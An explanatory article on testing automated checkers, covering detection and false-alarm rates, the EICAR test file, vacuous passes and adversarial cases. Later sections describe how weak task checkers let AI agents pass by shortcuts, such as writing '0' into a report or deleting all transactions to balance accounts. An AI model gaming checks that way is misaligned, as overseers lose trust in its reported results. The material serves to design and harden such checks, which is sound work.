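# How to test whether an automated checker catches adversarial cases and not only known-bad examples

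## What a checker does and what its tests have to show

An automated checker is a program or model that inspects an item and either accepts or refuses it. The item may be a file, a source code change, a finished build of a product, a proof or a chatbot's answer. Checkers include malware scanners, code analysers, release gates, safety classifiers and language models that grade other models' work. A checker fires when it refuses or flags an item. People and programs at later stages act on the verdict, usually without rechecking the item, so a wrong acceptance can pass through many stages before anyone notices it. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, traces 12 of the project's defects to its own tests. It ranks a false pass as the most dangerous output a test can produce, because the coding agent relies on it.

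Credential scanners, a familiar example, look for the passwords and access keys that programmers sometimes leave in their code, where anyone who can read the code can use them. GitHub, the code-hosting service, runs one called push protection. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, it blocks an upload of committed code if it detects a secret, and the programmer must then remove the secret or give a reason for going ahead, such as that the alarm is false. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) describes the standard design of such scanners as a table of regular expressions (formal patterns for strings of characters), usually with a backup rule that flags any string that looks random enough.

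A release gate does the same job for a finished product. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 checks used with an AI agent that builds interactive software on request. Some checks read the source code, while others load the build in a browser and probe it. The engineers wanted to know which checks should be able to block a release.

Language models also serve as graders. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand, where one model held the conversations and another scored them. People who read the full transcripts found that the automated gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another, largely because nobody had connected the gate to the grading model's scores.

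### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

An item is good or bad, and the checker accepts or refuses it, which gives four outcomes. The checker is right when it refuses a bad item (a correct refusal) or accepts a good one (a correct acceptance). It makes an error when it accepts a bad item (a miss) or refuses a good one (a false alarm). *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* also calls these errors misses and false alarms, and describes them as the classic mistakes of decision theory.

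The detection rate is the share of bad items on which the checker fires; other fields call it recall or sensitivity. The miss rate is the rest of the bad items, so the two add up to one. The false-positive rate is the share of good items on which the checker fires. Xu's counts for a check that fires on script errors show how the sums go:

| | Check fired | Check did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
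| Broken builds | 63 (correct refusals) | 172 (misses) | 235 |
| Acceptable builds | 15 (false alarms) | 300 (correct acceptances) | 315 |

The detection rate is 63/235, or about 27%, so the miss rate is about 73%. The false-positive rate is 15/315, or about 5%. This check still separated broken from acceptable builds better than any other in the suite.

Neither rate means much without the other. Another check in the same suite fired on 174 of 175 broken builds, a detection rate above 99%, but it also fired on all 175 acceptable ones. In a test made up only of bad examples, it would have looked nearly perfect. Xu therefore subtracts the false-positive rate from the detection rate. By this measure, the script-error check scores 0.22 and the other check scores just below zero.

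Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct. If 95 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 95% accurate but has a detection rate of zero.

Many publications also report precision, the share of alarms that are right. A scanner can have high precision and still miss most of the bad items. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a credential scanner called Titus had 78.4% precision but found only 20.6% of the credentials. Precision also changes with the share of bad items in the traffic, even if the checker stays the same. About 43% of the builds in the table were broken because Xu composed the sample that way. If only 10% were broken, the same check would flag 2.7% of all builds correctly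 and 4.3% wrongly, so most of its alarms would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested programs that look for fabricated citations, found that when 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of the best program's alarms are right.

Whether a false alarm or a wrong acceptance matters more depends on what happens after the verdict. A false alarm from push protection interrupts a programmer's work, so the gate described in Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* blocks only high-confidence secrets. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), language models search for proofs of olympiad problems and other models judge them. Wrong acceptance is the worse error there because it ends the search with an invalid proof, while a wrong refusal only delays the search. The system therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable. When the developers lowered the requirement to 14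 of 16 on an audit set, the share of incorrect proofs accepted rose from about 1% to 17%.

Comparing published rates requires checking which verdict each paper counts as positive. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, counts it as a "false positive" when a judge accepts a wrong answer, which is a miss in the terms above. Such acceptances made up roughly 60–65% of the errors of the study's three best judges.

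### Four questions behind one green result

Take an invented credential scanner, which a software company runs on every commit. Each night the engineers feed it one stored file containing a fake cloud key, the scanner refuses the file, and the test turns green. It is tempting to conclude that the scanner works. But that conclusion runs together four questions:

1. Did the checker run on the item?
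2. Can it fire at all?
3. Does it catch bad cases that its builders have not seen?
4. Does it catch bad cases that someone has built or picked to get through?

A recorded pass doesn't show that the checker ran, because many systems record a pass when the checker returns nothing. The pipeline that Xu examined recorded a skipped check as a pass, which is one form of what testers call a vacuous pass. The hypothetical scanner could reject the stored file every night on a test machine and still time out on every large commit during the day.

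A checker can run and still be unable to fire. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, argues that "nothing bad was found" is informative only after someone has shown that the detector can fire. One of Xu's checks, meant to detect blank screens, ran without errors but fired on none of 90 builds that people had labelled blank. The stored key shows that the invented scanner can fire, at least for the rule that matches the key.

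Passing a test on known keys is little evidence that a scanner will catch keys the engineers have not seen. In the scanner that Mishra studied, a 313-line test file covered 43 rules. A contributor who adds a rule to such a scanner typically writes one or two example credentials, nearly always inside double quotation marks and ending in a letter or digit. If the rule fails on credentials that end in some other character, these tests will not detect the failure.

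### Why unseen cases and adversarial cases differ

One of Mishra's findings shows the difference in the scanner's rule for keys from SendGrid, an email service. The rule required exactly 43 characters in the last part of the key, followed by a word boundary, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character. SendGrid keys may end in a hyphen, and a hyphen followed by a closing quotation mark forms no such boundary, so the rule did not match. The backup rule also missed these keys because its pattern excluded the dot that every SendGrid key contains. In ten repetitions, each with 120 hyphen-ending keys, the SendGrid rule matched none of them.

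The scanner misses SendGrid keys that end in a hyphen. The last character is drawn at random from 64 symbols, so the scanner misses about 1 in 64 (1.6%) of the keys that programmers leak by accident, a rate many teams would accept. A test with two randomly drawn keys would expose the fault only about 3 times in 100. But someone who wants a key to pass can keep requesting new ones from the provider until one ends in a hyphen, which would take 64 requests on average, and for that person the miss rate is 100%. Mishra measured only accidental leaks, but the 100% figure follows directly from the same fault.

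Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the checker accepts a bad item *x*, and let *D*(*x*) be the frequency with which *x* appears in ordinary traffic. A test on a random sample of unseen cases estimates the average, which is the sum of *D*(*x*)·*m*(*x*) over all bad items. An adversarial case is a bad item made or chosen to get the checker to accept it, and its author aims for the largest *m*(*x*) within reach, however small *D*(*x*) is. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same item, *m*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, so a single item that gets through brings the maximum to 1, even when the average is arbitrarily close to zero. *Odds Law* (2026) defines robustness by the worst case, counting a verifier as robust only if it accepts right answers more often, by a fixed factor, than it accepts wrong answers from the worst possible opponent.

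Someone can get an adversarial case past a checker without knowing where its weakness lies, by trying many times. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This can also happen without malice, because many AI systems generate a large number of candidate answers and keep one that a verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) concludes that such a system performs as if the verifier were perfect when there are few candidates, but that the verifier's wrong acceptances limit its performance when there are many.

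*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with computer programs. When the experimenters chose the best candidate by running the programs, quality rose steadily, to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. When they let a trained model choose, the model's scores also kept rising, but the true quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. A larger pool gave the model more chances to pick a program it overrated.

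Security engineers have long drawn the same distinction. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with a computer controlled by an opponent, which gives wrong answers at the worst moment. According to McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003), research on fault tolerance assumes that faults are independent and follow probability distributions, while security research treats them as dependent events caused by an intruder. An estimate from a random sample relies on the fault-tolerance assumption. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary keeps coming back. Old tests do not keep up with such an adversary because, as Anderson and Needham observe, one can always check a design for familiar errors, but now and then someone finds a new one. A flaw in a protocol that Needham had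 helped to design went unnoticed for seventeen years.

Some checkers limit wrong acceptances no matter how anyone found the candidate. *Odds Law* gives proof checkers and type systems as examples, because they are logically sound. Pattern lists, classifiers and model judges seldom have such a guarantee. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), one detector of manipulated images went from flagging all of them to flagging none once the attacker optimised against it. A collection of successful evasions also can't show a team how often ordinary bad items get through, because it wasn't drawn from ordinary traffic.

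### The oracle problem

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which items are bad. Testers call the means of knowing this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. It contrasts this with the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know in any but the most trivial cases. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester can score that answer only by knowing that a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. That rule is published, but most programs have no such rule to test against. Testing a checker is harder still, because the checker is already an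 oracle for the items it inspects, and its test needs a second oracle that does not depend on it. If the engineers in the invented company labelled as bad whatever their scanner refused, its detection rate would be 100% by construction.

Real labels fall somewhere in between. Xu counted a build as broken if a vision model had failed it or a user had complained, and calls these labels proxies because another checker in the same pipeline supplied some of them. Zhang and colleagues put in the extra work of full human reading to get better labels. For part of the work, Mishra needed no outside source of labels. A key remains a key when a programmer moves it from a quoted assignment to a configuration file, so a rule that fires in only one of those places must be wrong in one of them. This comparison does not catch a rule that misses the key in both places. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what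 one would point to in defence of any verdict, and the same question applies to the labels in a test set.

### The order of work

Some of these tests make sense only after others have succeeded, so their order matters. The team starts with the stored bad example because it takes almost no effort to run, but the team has to know exactly what it proves. The team then confirms that the checker ran on the item and that its finding reached the decision, and keeps confirming this in daily operation with harmless planted items and regular signals. Next, the team switches off each rule in turn to find out which ones work, and plants known faults in the checker's ordinary input to see how many it finds. To measure performance on unseen cases, the team withholds whole kinds of bad case from the people who tune the checker. The team tries to get a bad case accepted only after all of this, because getting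 past a checker that did not run reveals nothing about its rules. The team needs these results, and a record of the conditions behind them, before it can say what share of which bad cases its checker catches.

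## What a frozen known-bad case proves

A frozen known-bad case is a stored bad example that doesn't change between runs, such as the fake cloud key in the invented company's nightly test. If the scanner rejects the file containing that key, this shows that the scanner, as installed on the test machine, can detect that file. It is almost no evidence about whether the scanner would detect any other key.

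A scanner that only refused files containing this exact key would pass the test every night and miss every other credential. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a year of passes is still a sample of one key. Even if the engineers had drawn that key at random from all the credentials programmers leak, a scanner that misses 95% of them would have had a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. They instead picked a key they knew the scanner should recognise, which makes a pass even weaker evidence that it catches others.

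### The antivirus test file

Antivirus vendors have shared a frozen case, the EICAR test file, since the 1990s, and its users have written at length about what it can and can't show. The file is a string of 68 characters that most antivirus products flag as if it were a virus. According to *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), it contains no viral code. It is a working program for the old DOS operating system that only prints a message identifying itself. EICAR compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

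*Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) traces the file to CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers. CARO wanted something that a helpdesk operator could read out over the telephone, so that a caller could type it into a text editor and check that the scanner was working. Before that, vendors had their own test files, which other vendors' products ignored.

The original definition said only that the file must start with the 68 characters. Then someone released a worm, Bat/Bwg.a, whose code began with the same string, and many products reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) writes the resulting rule out as three conditions:

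1. The file starts with the unmodified string.
2. The file is no longer than 128 bytes.
3. Anything after the string is whitespace.

A scanner that meets this definition does an exact comparison. Modern products also look for suspicious behaviour, run programs in a sealed environment and use general patterns that cover families of malware. The EICAR file tests none of these methods, so a product would still flag it even if they all failed.

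### What one detection supports

In *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth*, Abrams (1999) argues for using the file more widely, but first explains that a detection proves only that the scanner, as currently configured, can detect the string in the specific file tested. Any further conclusion is an inference, and Abrams gives three examples where such an inference fails.

First, detecting the EICAR test file doesn't show that a scanner is up to date. Scanners of the period recognised viruses mainly by signatures, stored patterns that vendors updated regularly, and a detection shows only that the signatures are newer than the test file. A scanner with four-year-old signatures can still detect EICAR, but it will probably miss every macro virus (a virus carried by the small programs inside office documents).

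At least one product kept separate signature files for macro viruses, Trojans, standard viruses and EICAR. If that product flags EICAR, the user knows that the EICAR file is in place, but the other three could be missing. The stored cloud key has the same limit. Storing more examples improves detection slowly. In the verifier that Hill tested, sixteen stored bad cases together detected only 10 of 112 disabled refusals.

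Abrams's third example is a copy of the test file renamed EICAR.LZH, after a format for compressed archives. If the scanner flags this copy while scanning a directory, the user can conclude that it examines files with that extension. If the user selected the file by hand, a detection wouldn't show even that. Neither result shows that the scanner can find viruses inside LZH archives, because nothing in this file is compressed. To test that, the user has to compress the file first.

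Silence is ambiguous too. Abrams lists four possible reasons why a scanner might not react to the test file:

- The string may not be at the very start of the file.
- The product may not support the test file.
- The installation may be faulty.
- A second scanner on the same machine may have intercepted the file first.

Only the third is the fault the file was meant to reveal. Harley and colleagues describe a larger version of the fourth, in which an outside contractor's email scanner blocked test files before they reached the sites behind it. Staff at those sites complained that they could not test their own security.

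### The testers' guidance on misuse

AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, adopted its guidance on test files in February 2012 because people were increasingly using the EICAR file in tests it wasn't designed for. AMTSO says the file can check that a product is installed but should not be used to test how well it detects real malware. The guidance borrows a comparison from the makers of Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware. They likened detecting EICAR to pressing the red test button on a smoke detector, which shows that the battery has charge but doesn't expose the detector to smoke.

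AMTSO thinks even this comparison overstates what the test shows, since a beep suggests that everything is working. Harley and colleagues go further, saying that a detection shows only that the product is functioning in some manner. Both warn that a product may handle the test file differently from real malware, for example by displaying a different message. A company that uses the file to rehearse its response to an infection therefore sees only an approximation of what would happen.

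Harley and colleagues describe one misuse of the test file that led to the opposite mistake. Someone posting as "keepitsecret" put the file in a zip archive and ran nine scanners on it, and all nine flagged it. The poster then changed three letters of the message the file prints, turning "STANDARD" into "STANDING". Only three scanners flagged the altered file, and the poster concluded that the other six were crudely designed and that a small change would fool them.

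But the altered file is harmless and is no longer the test file, so the six scanners were right to ignore it. A 2010 conference paper made much the same mistake, counting it as a successful evasion when scanners correctly ignored the test file after it had been split, encrypted and padded. Neither experiment altered a virus, so they measured how strictly each product applied EICAR's definition of the test file and couldn't show whether a small change gets a virus past a scanner.

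### What stored cases do well

Installations do break, and a stored case is an easy way to check that the checker is running. Abrams mainly proposes a broader test, in which the tester makes many copies of the test file, keeping the string the same but varying the file name, the container and the way the file reaches the scanner. Because the scanner is known to react to the string, missing a copy suggests a problem with the route that copy took. Together, the results show which paths the scanner covers.

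Abrams gives many examples of gaps in these paths:

- **File types.** Several products fell short of a perfect score in *Virus Bulletin* magazine's March 1999 test because they did not scan screensaver files by default.
- **Archives.** The makers of a compression tool changed it so that zip files created on a floppy disk had a different header, and some scanners then missed infected files inside them. Abrams had yet to find a scanner that could read a cabinet archive (a Microsoft format) in which a file was split across two parts.
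- **Entry routes.** One product had a setting to scan every file but ignored it when the user started the scan from the right-click menu. Another, which was supposed to check files as programs used them, allowed Abrams to create the test file without an alarm because it did not monitor files as they closed.
- **Odd names.** One scanner skipped any directory whose name consisted of an extension with nothing before it.

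Testers can also use the same files to check what happens after a detection. Abrams once set a product to notify the "administrator" of infections, and the alert appeared on the screen of a colleague who happened to be logged on to Microsoft's network as an administrator.

Testers have since turned parts of this approach into public tools. EICAR offers four downloads: the plain file, a copy with a text extension, a zip archive containing the file, and a zip archive containing that archive. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects compressed malware* offers the file in several compression formats. It lists three reasons a download might succeed: wrong settings, a product that doesn't support the format, or a product that doesn't follow industry practice. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO unveils product setup check tools* (2013) reports that other AMTSO checks cover phishing pages,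 potentially unwanted programs and drive-by downloads, which can start when someone simply visits a web page.

Many products also consult an online database run by the vendor, and a misconfigured network can silently cut them off from it. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software is connected* tests this connection with a separate harmless file, CloudCar, which only the online lookup should flag. AMTSO's guidance requires the product to ignore CloudCar when the network is disconnected and flag it when connected. Testing both ways lets the tester tell whether the alarm came from the online lookup, which a single detection could not show.

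Some AI services have offered something similar. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran classifiers that could cut off a Claude model's answer when they detected a policy breach. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a fixed string to send as a prompt to test how their application handled a refusal. If the application displayed a sensible message, its refusal handling worked. The test did not show which harmful requests the classifiers would catch.

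Stored cases are also good at catching old faults that return. Abrams found that one product had lost another type of detection while its developers were adding support for Office 2000 files. The fix restored that detection but broke the Office 2000 support. Running the same files after every update would reveal each fault as soon as it appeared. For the SendGrid fault described earlier, the invented company's engineers could repair the rule, then store one key that ends in a hyphen and test it every night. That key would expose the fault every time it returned, whereas freshly drawn keys rarely would. Because the key never changes, it is useless as a sample of leaked credentials but well suited to testing for one known fault.

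### Known bugs and real vulnerabilities

Because one stored case proves so little, a team might collect hundreds. Researchers have done this for static analysers, which look for faults in source code without running it. Most of their large test sets are synthetic, meaning that people or programs inserted the bugs on purpose.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) notes that many evaluations on sets of synthetic bugs report detection rates of around 80%. One analyser, Infer, found an average of 79% of the bugs in four categories of the widely used Juliet Test Suite. However, synthetic bugs are fairly easy to spot because inserting one usually changes only a single instruction.

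Lipp and colleagues instead used 192 vulnerabilities that people had found and publicly reported in 27 real programs, with 1.15 million lines of code between them. They ran six analysers, five of them free and one commercial. A vulnerability can affect several functions (named blocks of code), and an analyser can flag the right function for the wrong reason, so the study scored the results in four ways. The commercial analyser was the best single tool under all four:

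| What counts as a detection | Missed by the best single analyser | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| At least one affected function flagged, for any reason | 47% | 30% |
| At least one affected function flagged, with the right class of fault | 70% | 57% |
| All affected functions flagged, for any reason | 64% | 43% |
| All affected functions flagged, with the right class of fault | 80% | 69% |

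The 47% figure is generous because any alarm in the right function counts as a detection. The combinations found more, but they also flagged an additional 15% of all the functions in the programs.

The gap between about 20% missed on synthetic bugs and 47% or more on real ones only roughly measures how misleading synthetic tests are, because the two sets of figures come from different studies that used different versions and settings. Lipp and colleagues had to use a 2018 version of Infer because newer ones would not run on their system. The analyser CodeQL produced no results for a group of programs called Binutils after more than two weeks of attempts, so the study counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed, which lowered its score. This failure does not affect the commercial tool's figures, though, and that tool's results on synthetic bugs alone could not have shown that it would miss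 about half of these real ones even under the most lenient scoring.

### Tuning to a public test set

A test set loses some of its value once the people who build the checker can see it, because they can improve the score without improving the checker. Even honest vendors may do this, because buyers compare products by their scores and a vendor that ignores the test loses customers.

*Why I Dislike Synthetic Tests* (2017), from the company that makes the static analyser PVS-Studio, is an unusually frank account of this pressure. A blogger had compared PVS-Studio with Cppcheck, a free rival, on a public test set from Toyota ITC and gave readers the impression that the two were about equally capable. The company disagreed and reviewed the tests its product had failed. In one, the program sets a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) to a random number and writes to that address. In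 the test set, this counts as an error because the random number might be zero, which is not a valid address.

PVS-Studio calls this code far-fetched and says that no one writes programs that way. But the post's author still asked colleagues to teach the analyser how the random-number function works, because people judge analysers by such test sets. The author promises that any such adjustments will be slight and won't take priority over useful work. PVS-Studio is defending its product, so it is not a neutral judge of a test that embarrassed it, but it had no reason to invent the author's request.

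The adjustments do not seem to have gone far. In a follow-up article, PVS-Studio (2022) says it had not touched the test set since the first article. The set has about 650 examples covering 51 kinds of mistake. The analyser passed every test for 12% of those kinds, at least three quarters of the tests for 27%, and at least half for 39%. An advertisement could give any of these percentages as the product's "coverage" of the test set.

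Some of the failures were deliberate. In one textbook example, the program sets a pointer to zero and writes to it on the next line. Cppcheck reports the error, but PVS-Studio does not. Programmers sometimes write such code on purpose to make a program crash, so the company configured its analyser to ignore it in functions whose names contain words such as "null", "crash" or "test", and the test function's name contained "null". According to PVS-Studio, switching off exceptions like this one would raise its score but would not help most users, because the exceptions reduce false alarms on real projects. The articles say little about the drawback, which is that an accidental error of this form would go unreported in a function with "error" in its name.

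Antivirus vendors came under the same pressure. Spycar was designed to test whether products reacted to suspicious behaviour. According to AMTSO, vendors write signatures for the Spycar programs, so a product can now pass without observing any behaviour. Earlier, some testers had scored products on harmless files from a commercial virus simulator, and vendors added detection for those files to avoid losing points.

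### Adding a known-good case

Bad cases alone cannot expose a checker that refuses everything, such as the one in Xu's suite that fired on nearly every build. The remedy is to store a good case as well and require the checker to accept it. Together the two cases rule out a checker that always accepts and one that always refuses. They still leave much room for error, and *ProbeAgent*, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how much.

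*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks to find out where AI agents fail. Each task consists of an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a checker, which is a small program that decides whether the agent has succeeded. Because the system writes a new checker for every task, each one needs testing before anyone can trust its results. As controls, the system first tests that the checker accepts the reference solution and rejects the work of an agent that does nothing. A separate language model then reads the instruction and the checker's code and looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. This model can reject a task but cannot repair it.

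Over 1,451 rounds of building, the execution checks rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected 638 more, all of which had passed both controls. At most 1,102 candidates reached the reviewer, so it rejected at least 58% of them. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was that the checker rewarded a shortcut that skipped the intended work. In 323 rounds the checker did not evaluate the outcome the instruction asked for, and in 255 it imposed a requirement the instruction did not mention. A round could have more than one of these faults.

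In an invented task, an agent is asked to add up a year of sales and save the total in a report. The checker confirms only that the report exists and contains a number. It handles both controls correctly. It accepts the reference solution, which calculates and saves the total, and rejects the idle agent's work, since that agent saves nothing. But it would also pass an agent that writes "0" in the report without opening the sales data. Huang and colleagues point out that neither control attempts such a shortcut.

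The reviewer is itself a model judge that uses the same underlying model as the builder. Its 565 findings may include false alarms, and it may have missed shortcuts that this model tends to overlook. But even if half of the findings were wrong, rewarded shortcuts would still have appeared in nearly one round in five. Doing nothing is about the easiest kind of bad work to reject, and stored bad cases tend to be similarly easy because people choose plainly bad examples.

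### Permitted and unwarranted inferences

The same observation can support one conclusion firmly and another, which sounds much like it, not at all.

| Observation | Permitted inference | Unwarranted inference |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner flags the EICAR file | The scanner is active and can flag this string in this file | It detects real viruses, or its signatures are current |
| A directory scan flags a copy named EICAR.LZH | The scan includes files with that extension | The scanner can look inside LZH archives |
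| The scanner flags a copy inside a zip archive | It can look inside that kind of zip archive | It can look inside nested or split archives |
| The scanner does not flag the plain test file | Something is wrong with the file, the setup or the product's support for the test | Its detection of real viruses is poor |
| The scanner ignores an altered test file | It applies the definition strictly | It would miss an altered virus |
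| After an update, a checker still refuses the stored example of a repaired fault | The fault has not returned in that form | The update broke nothing else |
| An analyser scores well on a public set of synthetic bugs | It finds bugs like those in the set | It finds a similar share of real vulnerabilities |
| A checker accepts a reference solution and refuses the work of an idle agent | Its verdict depends on what the agent submits | It refuses wrong answers, unfinished work and shortcuts |

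## Confirming that the checker ran and that its finding counted

The stored cloud key tests the invented company's scanner only on the test machine. For the thousands of real commits that arrive during the day, the engineers have only the scanner's record, which may show a pass for a commit the scanner never opened.

A vacuous pass occurs when a checker accepts something without examining what it was supposed to check. Hill describes a case in a program that verifies bundles of evidence files by recalculating their headline numbers. An outside auditor submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the true figure was 3, and replaced the contents of the evidence file with the four characters "null". He also updated the file's digital fingerprint to match, so the integrity check passed. With no data to recalculate from, the verifier found no mismatch and printed "PASS".

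### Trivially true formulas in hardware verification

Hardware engineers ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that take a description of a circuit and determine whether a formula holds in every possible run. A typical formula requires that every request is eventually acknowledged. If the circuit's simulated surroundings never produce a request, the formula is true, because only an unacknowledged request would make it false.

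Xu credits Beer and colleagues, who drew on verification work at IBM, with formalising the problem in 1997. Hill quotes their finding that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a design. They reported that each one pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The model checker correctly reported these formulas as valid, but an engineer who stopped at that result would have missed the problems.

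*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) summarises a test for vacuous passes. The engineer replaces part of the formula and reruns the model checker. If no replacement changes the answer, that part had no influence on the result, and the formula passes vacuously. For example, in the formula "every request is eventually acknowledged", the engineer could replace "is eventually acknowledged" with something impossible. If the formula still holds, no request ever occurs.

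This method requires a claim written separately from the program that tests it, and a model on which to test a changed claim. Jeon points out that an ordinary release gate may have neither, because its claim exists only as the code that computes the verdict.

### How counting violations passes an empty set

Many checkers reach their verdict in three steps:

1. Run every case and keep the results of those that finished.
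2. Count the results that show a violation.
3. If the count is zero, pass.

If no case finishes, step 1 produces an empty list, step 2 counts zero violations and step 3 passes. The rule tests whether *P*(*x*) holds for every *x* in a set *S*, which is true for any *P* when *S* is empty.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 gates with this kind of fault in their own catalogue of tasks for AI agents. All 47 had shipped and passed review. In one task, the agent has to repair a set of accounts that do not balance. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not enforce this.

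Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a reference file of known law reports, then verified each citation that matched the pattern. An invented case in a series missing from the file never matched, so the gate found no citations to verify and passed the document. Invented citations are especially likely to name such a series, so the gate was more likely to skip them than real ones.

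Reviewers miss these faults because every line is correct when read alone. Debits should equal credits, and transactions should have categories. The fault can also take more than one form in code. Sometimes the assertion sits inside a loop that never runs, and sometimes the program collects violations in a list and then asserts that the list is empty, which looks like an unconditional check. The first tool that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote to find such faults in their tests recognised only one of these forms.

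The remedy is to make the gate confirm that what it is checking exists before judging it. The accounts gate now keeps a list of the original transaction IDs and rejects the work if any are missing. This also catches an agent that deletes only the problematic rows, which a check for a non-empty file would miss.

### A release gate that passed for two weeks

Jeon's main example is a gate in front of a system that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. In the recorded run, one of the databases had not been initialised, so every case that needed it raised an error, and the gate marked those cases as unavailable.

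The checks that failed to run included both false-positive checks, which confirm that the detector stays silent when it should, and two of the eight consistency checks. The gate reported no false positives and no inconsistencies, and passed in 48 seconds. It finished quickly because much of the work had not happened, but a fast build looks healthy. The builds kept passing for about two weeks.

Two rules decided the outcome. The first counted violations among the finished cases, as in the three steps above. The second combined the finished cases with a logical "and", then tested whether the result was false. It passed this run because the six finished cases agreed and it ignored the two missing ones. If no cases had run, the result would have been a "no answer" marker, which is not equal to "false", so the rule would still have passed.

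Jeon traces the failure through five layers, each of which did something reasonable. For example, the startup procedure waited for only one of the two databases to be ready, and the step that loaded the data turned its error into a warning so that the run could continue. By the time the gate counted violations, the evidence of the failure was gone.

The repair had three main parts:

- **An expected count.** The gate compares the number of cases it evaluated with the number in the case definitions. A fixed number in the code would go out of date as soon as someone added a case.
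- **A third result.** Besides "pass" and "violate", the gate can return "unable to determine", which fails the build. The second rule now asks whether the combined result is anything other than true.
- **A test in which every case fails to run.** A set of inputs that all work can never expose a rule that passes an empty set.

The next build failed on the same result, six out of eight, that had been passing for two weeks. The build passed again only after the team fixed the causes and every case ran. Six of the eleven tests written for the repaired rule failed when run against the old code.

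The expected count has to be taken before any filtering. Jeon learned this from a second checker, which blocked commits containing terms that could identify the company. It dropped deleted files from its list before counting, so with four changed files, it reported that it had read three out of three. It also dropped renamed files, so someone could rename a file, add a forbidden term and still get a pass. A guard against empty lists did not help there, because the expected count was also zero.

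In one copy of the repository, that checker had never run automatically. The file that should have triggered it was present and executable, but nobody had configured Git, the version-control program, to look in the folder that held it. Jeon had taken the file's presence as evidence that the check was working.

Jeon studied one anonymised system, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the paper gives no basis for estimating how common such failures are. But the failure mechanism follows from the rule itself, and anyone can reproduce it with an empty list. The repaired gate fails when a case does not run, but it still passes when a detector runs and misses what it should find. One detector in the system was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the repaired gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped firing.

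### What to do with "unable to determine"

A team that adds a third result has to decide when a checker may return it and what happens next. Jeon's gate treats the third result as a failure, while *FinVerify* (2026), a system that verifies the work of AI agents in finance, keeps it separate. Its gate accepts a claim only if every required check passes, and rejects it only if a check proves a violation. If a required check cannot finish, or no check applies, the gate abstains. It also abstains when the only objection comes from a fallible component such as a trained model.

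Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish bad work from a gate's inability to judge by asking who was responsible for the file that caused the failure. If the gate cannot read a data file that the agent wrote, it should reject the work and let the agent try again. If the file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt cannot help, and the run should stop with an error. The two failures can look identical when they occur, so Bhardwaj and colleagues list in advance the files that the agent may not touch. An empty or unreadable piece of work therefore counts as bad work.

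They adopted this rule after 24 of their checkers had got it wrong, which also distorted their measurements. When they tested the gates on 233 deliberately damaged items, the gates returned "could not judge" on 84 of them. The analysis dropped those 84 from the total, and the error rate for the rest looked good. If the gates had refused all of the other 149, their recorded detection rate would have been 100%, even though they would have refused only 64% of the damaged items. A "could not judge" result prevents false passes only if the items that receive it stay in the total.

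### Checks that skip the worst cases

The 13 checks that Xu examined had an execution problem that was harder to see, because the skipped items were not random. Xu first tested which checks fired more often on broken builds than on acceptable ones. Testing 13 checks requires allowing for luck, because if all 13 were worthless and independent, the chance that at least one would look useful at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

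After a correction for this, only the script-error check described earlier and a check that reads metadata in the build's source code still showed signs of working. Two others had shown weaker signs before the correction. Xu could not distinguish the other nine from checks with no value as gates, and three of those never fired.

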